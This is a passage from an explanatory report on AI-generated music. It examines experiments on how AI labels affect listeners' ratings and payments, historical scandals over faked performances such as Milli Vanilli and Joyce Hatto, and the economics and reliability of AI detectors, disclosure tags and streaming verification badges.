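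Each group had only about 50 people, so the 11-point gap could easily be chance. With both moods combined, the only significant difference was between the correct and swapped labels, and it was barely significant. For ethical reasons, the researchers also had to warn all participants that some labels might be false, which probably weakened the effect. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning against relying on a single number. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri cite a 2023 study in which people who knew the music's origins rated human music 80% higher, while two thirds of those who didn't know preferred the AI music. The 80% figure is so far from other studies' results that it needs replicating.

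### Music with a job to do

In the same experiment, people chose both the track they preferred and the one that better produced the intended mood. Overall, 51% preferred the AI tracks and 43% the human ones, but 59% thought the human tracks were better at producing the mood, against 34% for the AI tracks.

Labels had little effect on this second judgement. The human tracks were favoured by 61% of the people who saw correct labels, 63% of those who saw none and 53% of those who saw swapped ones, and these differences were not significant. Listeners therefore appear to have heard something in the human tracks that suited their purpose better, even when they liked the AI track more. Among the people who saw no labels and preferred the upbeat AI track, 65% thought the human track was more invigorating.

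For a company that buys music for a gym or a sleep app, this is arguably the figure that matters. It would give human composers an advantage that needs no proof of origin, since the client can test which track works. But the evidence for this advantage is a comparison of two tracks by one producer with two unedited first attempts from Suno. In the calm pair, about half of the people without labels thought the AI track was more effective. The human tracks also came from Myndstream, where Ray Chaudhuri works. Generators have improved a good deal since September 2024, and a client today would ask for twenty versions and keep the best.

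Participants who strongly opposed AI in music chose the AI tracks two thirds of the time. Their opposition didn't lead them to avoid AI music when they didn't know, or were mistaken about, what they were listening to.

### What people say and what they pay

These effects would matter less to performers if people who rate AI work lower still pay the same for it, as readers did in the short-story experiment in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson ran that experiment with real money at stake.

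GPT-4 wrote the story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT wrote it, and the other half believed that Brown did. The story stopped midway, and each participant stated the most they would pay from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending and the most minutes of dull transcription they would do for it. The experimenters then randomly picked money or time and drew the required amount at random, as Imas and Madarász did with their T-shirts, so nobody could gain by misstating their maximum.

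Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) They were also somewhat less likely to remember who had spoken a particular line, so they may have read it less closely. But their offers differed from the other group's by only 0.2 cents, on an average of about 18 cents, and the time they were willing to work differed by 1.7%.

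Afterwards, Abel and Johnson asked people whether they would have offered a different amount if the author had been different. The 36% who said they would have paid more for human writing were asked why. Most said it is more meaningful, and nearly two thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation and slightly reduced reading time, but it did not reduce what they offered for the story's ending.

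This is the best available evidence that people overstate what human origin is worth to them, and a reason to doubt surveys in which large majorities promise to pay more for human work. But it doesn't show that the discount is zero. Abel and Johnson report that each extra standard deviation in a reader's rating went with 4.8 cents more in payment, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have cut offers by about 1.3 cents, or roughly 8%. The experiment could rule out only effects above 0.18 standard deviations, or between two and three cents on the reported figures. It could therefore have missed an 8% discount, which would be a large sum across a whole industry.

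The setting also worked against a premium. People halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, and a buyer in a shop doesn't have that incentive. The choice was also private, and Abel and Johnson point out that in ordinary life people might pay extra for human stories to be seen doing so. Edelblum and Poe's finding that listeners liked AI songs but were reluctant to share them is consistent with that suggestion. If it is right, a premium should be easier to find for things other people see, such as a record on a shelf or a band's T-shirt, than for a private stream.

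Economists can measure what people will pay more reliably than with a 50-cent bonus. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a study plan fixed in advance in June 2026, describes auctions of art prints and of mugs with haiku on them. Each bidder gets £12 and is told either that all the items are human-made or that all are AI-made. Four bidders submit sealed bids for each item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which encourages honest bids, as a random price does.

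The preparation makes the plan good. Before the auctions, the researchers test hundreds of images and poems on other people and keep only those whose origin people can't guess. They then match each human work with an AI work that people would pay about the same for without knowing the origin, so any gap in the bids should come from being told the origin. The auctions can measure the human premium, but without an uninformed group they can't show how much of it is a discount on AI and how much is a reward for being human. A similar auction of records or signed lyric sheets, with an uninformed group added, would settle much of what remains unclear about music.

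### Does the aversion fade?

Hostility to new technologies often fades, and anyone who invests in a certificate of human origin is betting that hostility to AI music won't. So far, surveys support that bet. The music data company Luminate found that net interest in the use of AI to make music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). A negative figure means that more people are put off than interested. The fall was especially sharp among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, listeners born since the late 1990s.

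The first of the three German studies asked 2,000 people about AI music in two waves, in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A majority were not averse to it. This study and the later survey covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Still, people seem to have minded AI music less when it was hypothetical.

Opinions of AI music hardened between Luminate's two surveys even as the songs got better, perhaps because people were hearing about it in the news and not just listening to it. A minute of listening was enough to close the gap in Edelblum and Poe's ratings. But The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust both made the news between the surveys, and someone who followed the news that summer and autumn learned about AI music mostly as a story about people being fooled. Luminate's figures can't confirm this explanation.

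Listeners' attitudes towards AI seem to affect how they experience music. Stammer and colleagues had 178 people each rate 18 AI-generated instrumentals from a set covering 15 subgenres. One group knew that an AI had composed them, another believed they came from film soundtracks, and a third had to guess for each one. A person's general attitude towards AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music and how strongly they felt it. The attitude questionnaire came after about an hour of listening, so a dull set of tracks might have made a few answers more negative. If attitudes do drive enjoyment, though, a public that is turning against AI will discount AI music more heavily over time.

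Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found no link between people's opinions on AI in music and the tracks they chose. Two thirds of their participants were given false labels or none, so most could not reliably apply their opinions.

Experiments on writing give little sign that aversion is only a reaction to novelty. Abel and Johnson found that the effects of the AI label did not differ significantly between people who knew a lot about AI and people who knew little. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* tested several methods of reducing the penalty that had looked promising in earlier research, but the penalty persisted through all of them, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026).

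Answering the question would require following the same listeners for a year or two as AI songs became part of their ordinary listening, and none of these studies did that. In Luminate's figures, interest is falling fastest among the youngest listeners, which counts against the common expectation that aversion will die out as people who grew up with the technology replace older listeners.

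## What happened when earlier audiences learned a performance was faked or mechanical

Listening experiments last minutes, and most participants risk nothing. Past scandals over faked performances are messier evidence, but the buyers had spent their own money and the consequences unfolded over years. Machines have also openly replaced players for a century, so we can compare audiences' reactions to deception with their reactions to openly mechanical music.

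### Milli Vanilli

In 1989 the Munich pop duo Milli Vanilli had three number-one singles in the United States. Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan danced in the videos and toured, while studio vocalists, including Brad Howell, John Davis and Charles Shaw, sang on the records. In November 1990, when the duo were pressing to sing on the next album, their producer Frank Farian fired them and told the press that they had never sung on the first. The first album had sold 7 million copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli Is Really a Marcel Marceau Act* (1990).

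Institutions reacted first. Within a week the Recording Academy revoked Milli Vanilli's Grammy for best new artist. No artist had been made to return one in the awards' 33-year history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli to Forfeit Best New Artist Grammy*. Radio stations dropped the songs, and the duo's American label, Arista, deleted the album from its catalogue. The performance scholar Philip Auslander interprets the episode as the industry's defence of live performance.

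Milli Vanilli fans filed at least 26 lawsuits, and Arista offered them discounts on future purchases. The label estimated the offer would cost at least $25 million, according to The New York Times' *Judge Rejects Milli Vanilli Refund Plan* (1991). A Chicago judge rejected the offer, which required customers to buy more records to get their money back. Two weeks later he accepted cash refunds of $1 for a single, $2 for an album or cassette, $3 for a CD and $2.50 for a concert ticket, and buyers could keep their recordings, according to The New York Times' *Small Victory for Milli Vanilli Fans* (1991).

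Fans kept the music, so the refund is a rough price for the false credit alone. The two sides settled on $3 for a CD, about a fifth of what one cost at the time. Up to 10 million Americans were eligible, but Marty Diamond, a former Arista executive, estimated that about 50 claimed, for a total of at most $150. Many more than 50 people surely minded, but few keep the receipt for a cassette, and a $2 refund is hardly worth the trouble of claiming.

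Some observers thought that the buyers had lost nothing. Lionel Sobel, a law professor, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Judge Rejects Offer to Settle ‘Vanilligate’ Suit* (1991) that people had wanted a record with a certain sound and "That is the sound they got." Formalists make the same argument about forged paintings. *Bought the Record?*, a column in the same newspaper, made the point more rudely and reported that fans were going into shops to demand refunds.

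Milli Vanilli's fans could have learned earlier that the duo also mimed in concert. At a show in Connecticut in July 1989, the vocal track stuck and repeated while the duo kept miming, until they ran off the stage. The audience took it as part of the show, and two of the duo's three number-one singles came afterwards. Few newspapers covered the incident, so it is only weak evidence that fans tolerated miming. Still, it suggests that they could forgive miming but not learning that the voices belonged to other people.

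In 1991 Farian released an album by "the Real Milli Vanilli", with Howell and Davis singing, but it never came out in the United States under that name. Morvan and Pilatus made an album with their own voices in 1993, and it sold about 2,000 copies. The duo had a tiny label and a ruined reputation, so this was hardly a fair test. Still, the buyers who had sued over the fake singing showed almost no interest in hearing the duo's own voices.

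Pilatus died of an overdose in 1998, but Milli Vanilli's recordings later regained popularity. In 2024 a Netflix drama used two of them, and an EP of the hits entered the Billboard album chart, although it was well known by then that the duo hadn't sung on it. The Recording Academy later nominated Morvan for the audiobook of his memoir, and Michigan Public's *Milli Vanilli used to be Grammys poison… but not anymore* (2025) noted the reversal.

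### Joyce Hatto

Joyce Hatto was an English pianist with a modest concert career in the 1950s and 1960s. From the 1990s her husband, William Barrington-Coupe, issued about 100 CDs under her name, covering far more of the repertoire than one pianist normally masters. Hatto was in her seventies and had cancer. Enthusiasts promoted the discs in internet groups, and critics later promoted them too.

Barrington-Coupe had taken other pianists' recordings. *'I did it for my wife'* (Smith, 2007), in the magazine Gramophone, reports his confession. He said he began by patching over the moments when Hatto grunted in pain, then borrowed longer passages and learned to stretch their timing to hide the source. This was more or less the case Dutton had imagined, a Liszt recording whose speed engineers had altered.

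Nobody caught the Joyce Hatto fraud by listening alone. In February 2007 Brian Ventura, a music lover in New York State, put a Hatto disc of Liszt studies into a computer, and iTunes identified the pianist as László Simon. Hurwitz (2007), in *Will the Real Joyce Hatto Please Stand Up!*, defended the critics, arguing that no one can recognise more than a handful of recordings blind, so a reviewer has to begin by trusting the name on the disc. The pianist's identity was therefore a credence good, which even professional reviewers had to take on trust.

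The Hatto hoax also accidentally tested whether a performer's name affects how critics judge a recording. The journalist Mark Singer told WNYC Studios (2007) about a distinguished critic who praised Hatto's Rachmaninoff concerto 15 years after panning the same performance under the real pianist's name. That looks like a premium for a moving life story, although a critic's taste can change in 15 years. Hurwitz describes a counterexample in which one reviewer gave 8 out of 10 for artistic quality both to Hatto's Messiaen and to the Paul Kim recording that appeared to be its source.

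Little money was involved. By Barrington-Coupe's count, the label sold 3,051 discs in the year before April 2006 and 5,595 in the following eleven months or so, after Gramophone ran an admiring feature on Hatto. Those totals include other artists' discs and come from a man who had just confessed to fraud. After the exposure, he said he had destroyed the stock.

The pianists he copied benefited when the fraud was exposed. Simon had sold perhaps 50 CDs in the previous year, according to Singer, and people now bought more. This is one reason nobody sued, since a plaintiff would have had to prove a loss. The performances that listeners had admired were real but credited to the wrong pianist. The reviewer Jed Distler stood by his praise of the Hatto discs and looked forward to redirecting it to whoever had played on them.

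### Mamoru Samuragochi

The Japanese composer Mamoru Samuragochi claimed to be completely deaf and to have written an 80-minute symphony, "Hiroshima", by relying on perfect pitch. Nippon Columbia released it on CD in July 2011 and had sold only 7,000 copies by November 2012, when the public broadcaster NHK told his life story. *CD of symphony composed by deaf second-generation A-bomb survivor reaps attention* (Yamamoto, 2012) reported that shipments passed 50,000 within weeks of the broadcast. NHK broadcast a full documentary the following March, and total sales reached about 180,000.

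About 96% of the copies were sold after the story of who made the record appeared on television, although the sound on the disc had not changed. Publicity explains some of those sales, because viewers also learned that the record existed. But there would have been no programme without the story.

In February 2014 Takashi Niigaki, a part-time music teacher, revealed that he had written Samuragochi's music for 18 years, for 7 million yen in total, then less than $70,000. He also said that Samuragochi could hear. Niigaki told reporters he came forward because an Olympic figure skater was about to perform to one of the pieces, according to The Diplomat's *Japan’s Beethoven Used Ghostwriter and Isn’t Deaf* (2014). Another composer, Takeo Noguchi, had already questioned Samuragochi's story in a news monthly, after music magazines that carried the record label's advertising rejected his article.

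The punishment again came from sellers and officials. Nippon Columbia halted distribution, the publisher withdrew the scores, and the city of Hiroshima moved to take back an award. Anime News Network (2014) reported that the concert promoter cancelled the tour and refunded ticket buyers. The promoter later sued Samuragochi for 61 million yen, about $520,000, according to Rappler's *Fake Japanese 'Beethoven' faces damage lawsuit* (2014).

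Demand for "Hiroshima" rose after the exposure. The recording sold more than 2,000 copies in the following week and topped Japan's classical chart, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Japan’s Beethoven’ Admits He’s Not Totally Deaf, Used Ghostwriters* (2014). Buyers may have been curious, or hurrying to get a copy before the label withdrew it. Those sales are the only direct measure of demand after a revelation in any of these three scandals. The labels then took the records off sale, so nobody can know what price they would have settled at.

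Niigaki had expected his career to end. Instead, fellow musicians organised a concert for him, television producers booked him as a comic guest, and an orchestra near Hiroshima that had once performed the disputed symphony commissioned a new one from him, "Litany". He told The Japan Times (2016) that he wanted audiences to know this one was his.

### Miming to one's own voice

At Barack Obama's second inauguration in January 2013, Beyoncé sang along to her own recording of the American national anthem. The press found out within a day or so and covered it for more than a week. At a press conference before the Super Bowl, Beyoncé sang the anthem unaccompanied, then explained that there had been no time to rehearse with the band. Her world tour, which began that spring, grossed about $230 million.

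Beyoncé was already a far bigger star than Milli Vanilli and had shown on many stages that she could sing. The deceptions also differed. Both acts mimed to audiences that expected live singing, but Beyoncé's audience heard her own voice, and she could answer anyone who doubted it by singing for a minute in a hotel or a press room. When reporters demanded the same of Morvan and Pilatus in 1990, the two men sang and the room applauded, but this proved only that they could sing, not that they had sung on their records.

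### Machines in plain sight

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that player pianos and phonographs would lead Americans to stop learning instruments and would lower musical taste. He also objected that manufacturers paid composers nothing for the rolls and discs they sold. In 1909, Congress required a royalty of two cents a copy. Sousa's own band had been making records for years before the essay, usually with someone else conducting.

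Buyers ignored the warning, and by the early 1920s player pianos made up around half of American piano production, although they cost more than ordinary pianos. Some customers would still pay extra for a particular person's playing. Manufacturers developed "reproducing" pianos that copied a pianist's timing and dynamics, and advertised rolls recorded by famous players such as Paderewski and Rachmaninoff. These rolls generally sold for more than those a technician had punched from the sheet music.

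Cinema musicians had no such names to sell. In the 1920s most American cinemas employed live musicians, from a single organist to an orchestra, to accompany silent films. After *The Jazz Singer* (1927), theatre owners installed sound equipment and dismissed the musicians. The American Federation of Musicians responded around 1930 with a newspaper campaign that cost more than $500,000. Its cartoons showed a robot musician foisting canned music on the public, and a coupon invited readers to join a Music Defense League in support of "living music".

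Signing a coupon was free, and the campaign failed at the box office. The film industry estimated that weekly attendance rose from about 57 million in 1927 to about 90 million in 1930. The historian James Kraft estimates in *Stage to Studio* (1996) that about 20,000 theatre musicians, perhaps a quarter of the country's professional instrumentalists, had lost their jobs by 1934. Most lost them to the soundtrack, and the Depression made it harder to find other work.

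Audiences may have accepted sound films for their speech, or for recorded scores that could be better than local ones, while still valuing live playing. Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* in 1926 with no dialogue but with a recorded score by the New York Philharmonic, which few small towns could have hired. The clearest sign that performers' names mattered is that the organist Jesse Crawford, a star in his own right, stayed at the Paramount in New York until 1933. Patrons could miss him more easily than a second violinist, whom hardly anyone could name.

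Half a century later, some British musicians objected to synthesisers that could imitate a string section. Barry Manilow toured Britain in early 1982 with synthesisers in place of much of the orchestra, and in May the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union voted to seek a ban on electronic devices that could recreate the sounds of conventional instruments. The union never made this national policy. That July the Human League, a Sheffield group whose hits relied almost entirely on synthesisers, reached number one in the United States.

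Several of the rock band Queen's 1970s albums carried a sleeve note saying that the band had used no synthesisers, so that buyers wouldn't mistake the layered guitars and voices for electronics. The note was something like a certificate of human origin. In 1980 the band dropped it and used a synthesiser on *The Game*, which became their only number-one album in the United States. The note may have pleased fans who read sleeves, but dropping it evidently didn't drive many buyers away.

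Auto-Tune, software that corrects a singer's pitch, went on sale in 1997. It can work inaudibly, but extreme settings can make a voice jump between notes like a keyboard. Cher's "Believe" (1998) made the extreme effect famous. Its producers at first told a trade magazine that they had used a different device, to keep their method secret, but the song did not suffer when the truth came out. The singer T-Pain built a career on the effect, and by 2009 enough performers had copied it for Jay-Z to release "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)". Performers kept using it, and it is now an ordinary style in pop and hip-hop.

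The same software caused anger in 2010, when viewers of the British talent show *The X Factor* noticed that producers had used it to correct the pitch of a contestant's audition. The show existed to compare voices, so the correction misled the people who would vote on them. Producers promised to stop. That December's final drew the largest audience in the show's history.

### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

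Audiences in these cases punished false claims about a named person far more than the use of machines. Nobody won a refund for Cher's "Believe" or sued over the Human League's synthesizers. Open use of machines could still destroy livelihoods, as it did for cinema musicians, because audiences did not care about the change.

Moral disapproval of musicians who misbehave also doesn't fully explain the pattern. In *How the Record Industry Ruthlessly Punished Milli Vanilli for Anticipating the Future*, the music historian Ted Gioia compares the duo with performers who committed violent crimes. Rick James returned to the Billboard chart after prison, and fans still cherish the records of Phil Spector, who died while serving a sentence for murder. A false credit misleads record buyers about what they are buying, whereas a performer's crime does not.

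Buyers barely reacted, however, when C+C Music Factory did almost exactly what Milli Vanilli had done. In February 1991, three months after Farian's confession, the group reached number one in the United States with "Gonna Make You Sweat". Martha Wash sang the powerful female vocal, but the video showed a slimmer singer, Zelma Davis, miming to it. Wash sued, and the group went on having hits.

The most likely explanation is that the act sold itself as two producers with a changing cast, so few fans felt they had a relationship with Davis. It was also dance music, where knowing that an AI made a track seems to matter least. Farian defended himself in 1990 by arguing that groups such as the Village People and the Archies had not sung their own records. The Archies, at least, were cartoon characters, so their fans had no reason to feel cheated.

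The pattern is also skewed by which cases are remembered. Historians remember Milli Vanilli because the backlash was so large, while many session singers who stood in for better-looking performers have been forgotten. False credits therefore probably cost people money less often than the best-known cases suggest. Listeners also did less than those cases suggest, since labels, broadcasters and prize committees imposed most of the penalties. Those institutions were protecting their own reputations, and that motive may encourage honest labeling more reliably than listeners' outrage does.

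### What earlier audiences never faced

A person still performed in all these cases, so no earlier audience learned that a voice it loved had no singer. Howell, Davis and Shaw sang for Milli Vanilli, Simon played Liszt, and Niigaki wrote a symphony for a human orchestra. Hollywood's studio players recorded the film scores, a keyboard player pressed the keys of the synthesiser, and Cher sang "Believe". Even the player piano usually played music that a person had arranged.

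In earlier cases, the truth usually gave listeners someone else to admire. Distler could move his praise from Hatto to Simon, and an orchestra could commission Niigaki. A fan who discovers that a ballad came from a text prompt has no real performer to look up. Thousands of singers contributed something through the recordings used to train the model, but no listener could pick them out. The disappointment could be deeper than in 1990 because nobody ever meant the words, or it could equally be milder because no hidden singer was denied credit.

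Earlier machines were also easy to recognise by ear. Few people mistook a drum machine for a drummer or Cher's stepped notes for her natural voice, so audiences could get used to the new sound and come to like it for itself. Generative audio mostly imitates people, and the people who make it can keep quiet about how they made it. A listener who finds out later is in the position of a Milli Vanilli fan, even if the maker thinks of the software as just another synthesiser.

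The closest precedent for an AI act such as The Velvet Sundown may be René Köhler, a conductor invented for the Hatto hoax. Barrington-Coupe made him up to explain the orchestra on Hatto's concerto discs, and gave him a biography in which he survived Treblinka and 25 years in the Gulag. Köhler had admirers and a discography. But real conductors had led all the performances credited to him, and listeners could identify them once they could match the recordings.

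## How human origin can be verified, and what an unreliable label does to the price

The Joyce Hatto fraud came to light because a computer could match her discs to the original recordings. A song generated by a model has no earlier recording to match, so someone has to verify its origin another way.

The human origin of a recording is a credence quality, meaning one that buyers cannot check even after listening. Organic farming is another, since people who eat a carrot never learn whether the farmer sprayed it. A seller can lie about such a quality without losing customers, so honest sellers need something besides their own word to back their claims.

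### The seller's word

The cheapest way to label AI music is to ask record labels and distributors to declare it. Most independent musicians reach streaming services through a distributor, such as TuneCore or DistroKid, which delivers their files for a fee or a share of royalties.

In March 2026 Apple Music introduced tags that let suppliers state that AI made a material portion of a track, composition, music video or piece of artwork, as Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported. In August Apple told suppliers that the tags were becoming compulsory and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label on tagged songs later in the year. According to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*, Apple has not said how much counts as a material portion, or what happens to a supplier who leaves a track untagged. Apple also has its own detection software,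 but has not said whether it will use the software to check the tags.

On July 10, 2026, the record industry's main trade bodies, the RIAA in the United States and the IFPI worldwide, proposed two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". Associations of independent labels, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA backed the plan, according to RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program To Distinguish Generative AI* (2026). Spotify's AI Credits let musicians describe how they used AI on a song, and the company says it receives tens of thousands of these a day.

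Uploaders can leave AI use undeclared, either deliberately or because they don't know about it. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, told Billboard that every record label in the world delivers some AI music, perhaps unknowingly. A record label that licenses a backing track from a freelance producer can pass on a false declaration in good faith.

Unlabeled AI music is evidently common on streaming services. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a major record label's internal report on AI-generated tracks that have millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube.

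### What silence does to the price

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden defects can ruin a market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw and the price falls further. Undeclared AI music could have the same effect on the market for human performance.

The following example reuses the invented prices from the start, $10 for a song that buyers know is human-made and $6 for one they know is AI-made. Only the mix of human and AI songs comes from data. In April 2026, 44% of the tracks arriving at Deezer each day were fully AI-generated, according to *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026).

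Of every 100 new tracks, 56 are human and 44 are AI-made. Without labels, buyers who know these odds pay 0.56 × $10 + 0.44 × $6 = $8.24 for any track. If uploaders declare a fifth of the AI tracks, about 35 undeclared ones remain among the 56 human ones. An unlabelled track is then human with probability 56 ÷ 91.2, or 61%, and buyers pay $8.46 for it. The declarations raise the price of both human work and undeclared AI work by only 22 cents, and each uploader who declares gives up $2.46 by selling at $6 instead.

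Suppose the cost of making a human-performed song, divided by the number of copies its performer expects to sell, ranges evenly from $7 to $9.50. All of these songs are worth making, because buyers who knew their origin would pay $10 a copy. But at a price of $8.46, about 42% of the performers lose money on each copy and stop. Human songs then make up a smaller share of a market with the same number of undeclared AI songs, so buyers lower their offers and more performers leave.

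| Round | Human tracks | Undeclared AI tracks | Chance an unlabelled track is human | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 35 | 61% | $8.46 |
| 2 | 33 | 35 | 48% | $7.92 |
| 3 | 21 | 35 | 37% | $7.48 |
| 4 | 11 | 35 | 23% | $6.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 0% | $6.00 |

At $6.94 even the performer with the lowest costs loses money, so the human songs disappear although every buyer wanted them. Buyers' tastes haven't changed, and in the last round they would still pay $4 more for a human song.

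A detector could prevent this. Suppose one catches 95% of the AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. About 55 human tracks and 2 AI tracks then go unflagged, so an unflagged track is human with probability 96% and sells for $9.85, which covers every performer's costs. AI uploaders also gain little by hiding the origin of their tracks. An undisclosed AI track has a 5% chance of selling for $9.85 and otherwise sells for about $6. The average is roughly $6.24, only 24 cents more than the uploader would get by disclosing.

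The real market would unravel more slowly. Many musicians record at a loss, for love or to sell concert tickets. The 44% is also a share of uploads, and people don't choose songs at random from the day's uploads. Deezer estimates that AI tracks get between 1% and 3% of its streams. If buyers think a typical play has a 2% chance of being AI, the unlabelled price is $9.92, and proof of human origin adds only eight cents. So a well-known singer has little to gain from a certificate. An unknown singer, whose songs listeners have no reason to trust more than the average upload, could gain up to $1.54.

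### Detectors

A detector looks for traces that generators leave in sound. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago study, tested four detectors on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human songs. The best was of the type that Deezer uses, which searches a song's frequencies for regular peaks that the generators produce. It caught 99.6% of the AI songs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the next best detector caught 68% of the AI songs.

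That is far better than the detector in the example, but 0.1% of 1,000 songs is one song, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher. All the human songs also came out before 2021. Musicians have since adopted AI tools for mixing and mastering, and this test could not measure how often those tools trigger a flag.

Even a low false-alarm rate would mislabel many human tracks. Deezer's April figures imply about 95,000 new human tracks a day, so a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 95 of them daily, and a rate of 1% about 950. Flags are also less reliable among older tracks, because far fewer of those are AI-made. Among new uploads, the 95% detector would be wrong about roughly one flagged track in 75. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 5% of Spotify's whole catalogue is AI-made, and at that share one flag in six would fall on a human recording.

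Detectors can also miss generated songs. Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their detector recognised only songs from certain generators (Michigan Public, 2025). Uploaders can also evade detectors on purpose, although Deezer told the Chicago team it had seen little evidence of anyone trying.

A good detector helps only if someone runs it. In November and December 2025, Wu and colleagues created a fictitious artist for each of 11 distributors and uploaded eight fully AI-generated songs to each, an instrumental and a song with lyrics from each of four generators. Nine distributors identified none of the eight as AI. Landr identified six and Amuse four, but both approved the songs because they allow AI music. Five of the 11 had policies against distributing AI music, but four of those five approved every song. Two of those four, CD Baby and Offstep, said people reviewed each submission.

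Two distributors together rejected 15 of the 88 songs for reasons unrelated to AI. Streaming services then accepted nearly all of the other 73. Ditto identified none as AI and Amuse identified half, although both work with the same detection company. That suggests the distributors' settings, or whether they ran the software at all, mattered as much as the software.

The test is biased toward less strict distributors because the researchers left out those that ask for identity documents. However, only three of the 18 distributors on their original list checked identity, and the ones they tested were open to anyone with a Suno subscription.

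### Musicians who have to prove themselves

TuneCore passed all eight Chicago songs in late 2025. In April 2026 its parent company, Believe, announced that it would use detection to block music from unlicensed generators, even if AI had supplied only part of a track, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). The same month, TuneCore flagged a new record by Zao, an American metalcore band that had used the company for more than ten years. The band published screenshots of its recording session and pointed out that it had left in the breaths and drumming mistakes. At first the band could not reach a person at TuneCore, according to the Chinese report, but the dispute ended in its favour.

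TuneCore refused a song from *So Many Roads*, an album by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, citing signs of unlicensed generative AI. He showed the studio and the musicians on social media, appealed for a human reviewer, and in August released the album without the song. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026), Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, said such cases are increasingly common. He advised producers to check for drums locked exactly to the beat and for heavy Auto-Tune, because software can mistake both for AI. Musicians may therefore have to play less precisely to avoid being flagged.

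Detection errors probably vary by genre. Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, gets the most false positives, along with darkwave and post-punk. Dance listeners cared least about an AI label in the German pricing experiment, but a track that a distributor rejects earns nothing, whatever listeners think.

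Accusations also hurt musicians much more than distributors. A distributor that wrongly rejects a song loses a few dollars in fees, but one that lets AI music through may face a lawsuit, so distributors are under pressure to screen strictly. Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in September 2026, accusing it of distributing infringing recordings and low-quality AI content, which DistroKid denies. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complains that the crackdown is deleting real artists.

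In the pricing example, the detector falsely flags the songs of 1 in 100 human singers, who then sell them for about $6, the price of an AI song, instead of $9.85. The other 99 are much better off than they would be with no detector, but their gain depends on an appeals process that can correct false flags.

It is hard to know how many flagged musicians are innocent. SubmitHub, a service that sends musicians' songs to playlist curators, asked the artists whose 2026 releases its software had flagged, and 31% said they had used no AI. SubmitHub also says that nearly one in three AI creators conceal their use of it. This appears to be the same figure, with every denial counted as a lie. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* allows that the denials could reflect both lies and detection errors. SubmitHub cites a third-party accuracy figure of 99.4% for the software. If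 that held for these songs, only about one flag in 100 would be an error, and nearly all the denials would be false or mistaken. If the software does worse on real releases than in tests, many more of the artists are telling the truth. Some may also have used a bought sample without knowing it was AI-generated.

Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years of experience, remade a song he had first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for feedback. About 10% brought up AI without using any detection software, and some doubted he had made the song himself.

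### Records from the generator and from the studio

A provenance record avoids guesswork if whoever writes it was there when the recording was made. Companies that run generators are well placed to write one. Suno and Udio both put an inaudible watermark in their output, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI problem is so bad random people are stepping in*. A watermark identifies a song from a cooperating company, but a missing one proves much less, because anyone can run an open-source generator that adds none. The Chicago team made half its songs with two such programs.

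The transparency duties in the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026). The Act requires companies that supply generators to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing persons, places or events, so a song by an invented singer may not count. The Act does not create a matching record for human recordings, and microphones do not add one.

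Human musicians have to gather their own evidence that a recording is not AI-generated. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music asks for the project files from the recording software, raw demos or separate instrument tracks, and footage of the song being written or produced. It also asks for long-standing social media accounts, film of live performances and press coverage, and promises a decision within seven days.

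This is sensible evidence because an honest band can supply it with almost no effort, while a faker has to work to produce it. It could become somewhat less useful over time, since generators can produce separate instrument tracks too. A bigger weakness is that Ditto asks for it only after an accusation, so the listener never sees it. A teenager with a first song can supply the project files but has no press cuttings or old concert footage.

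### Badges and recommendations

In April 2026 Spotify, the largest streaming service, introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge, its closest equivalent to a label for human artists. Employees review each profile. To qualify, an artist normally needs at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three months in a row, 1,000 followers, and public signs of authenticity such as linked social accounts, concert dates or merchandise. Spotify says the badge covers more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for.

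The badge verifies the artist but not each performance. Artists who use AI tools responsibly remain eligible, so a verified singer could release a track with a synthetic vocal. The threshold also limits the badge mainly to artists whose fans already know who they are, for whom proof is worth eight cents in the pricing example. SubmitHub's founder reports seeing the badge on an artist with only 500 monthly listeners and calls the system inconsistent, although Spotify makes exceptions for artists it considers culturally important.

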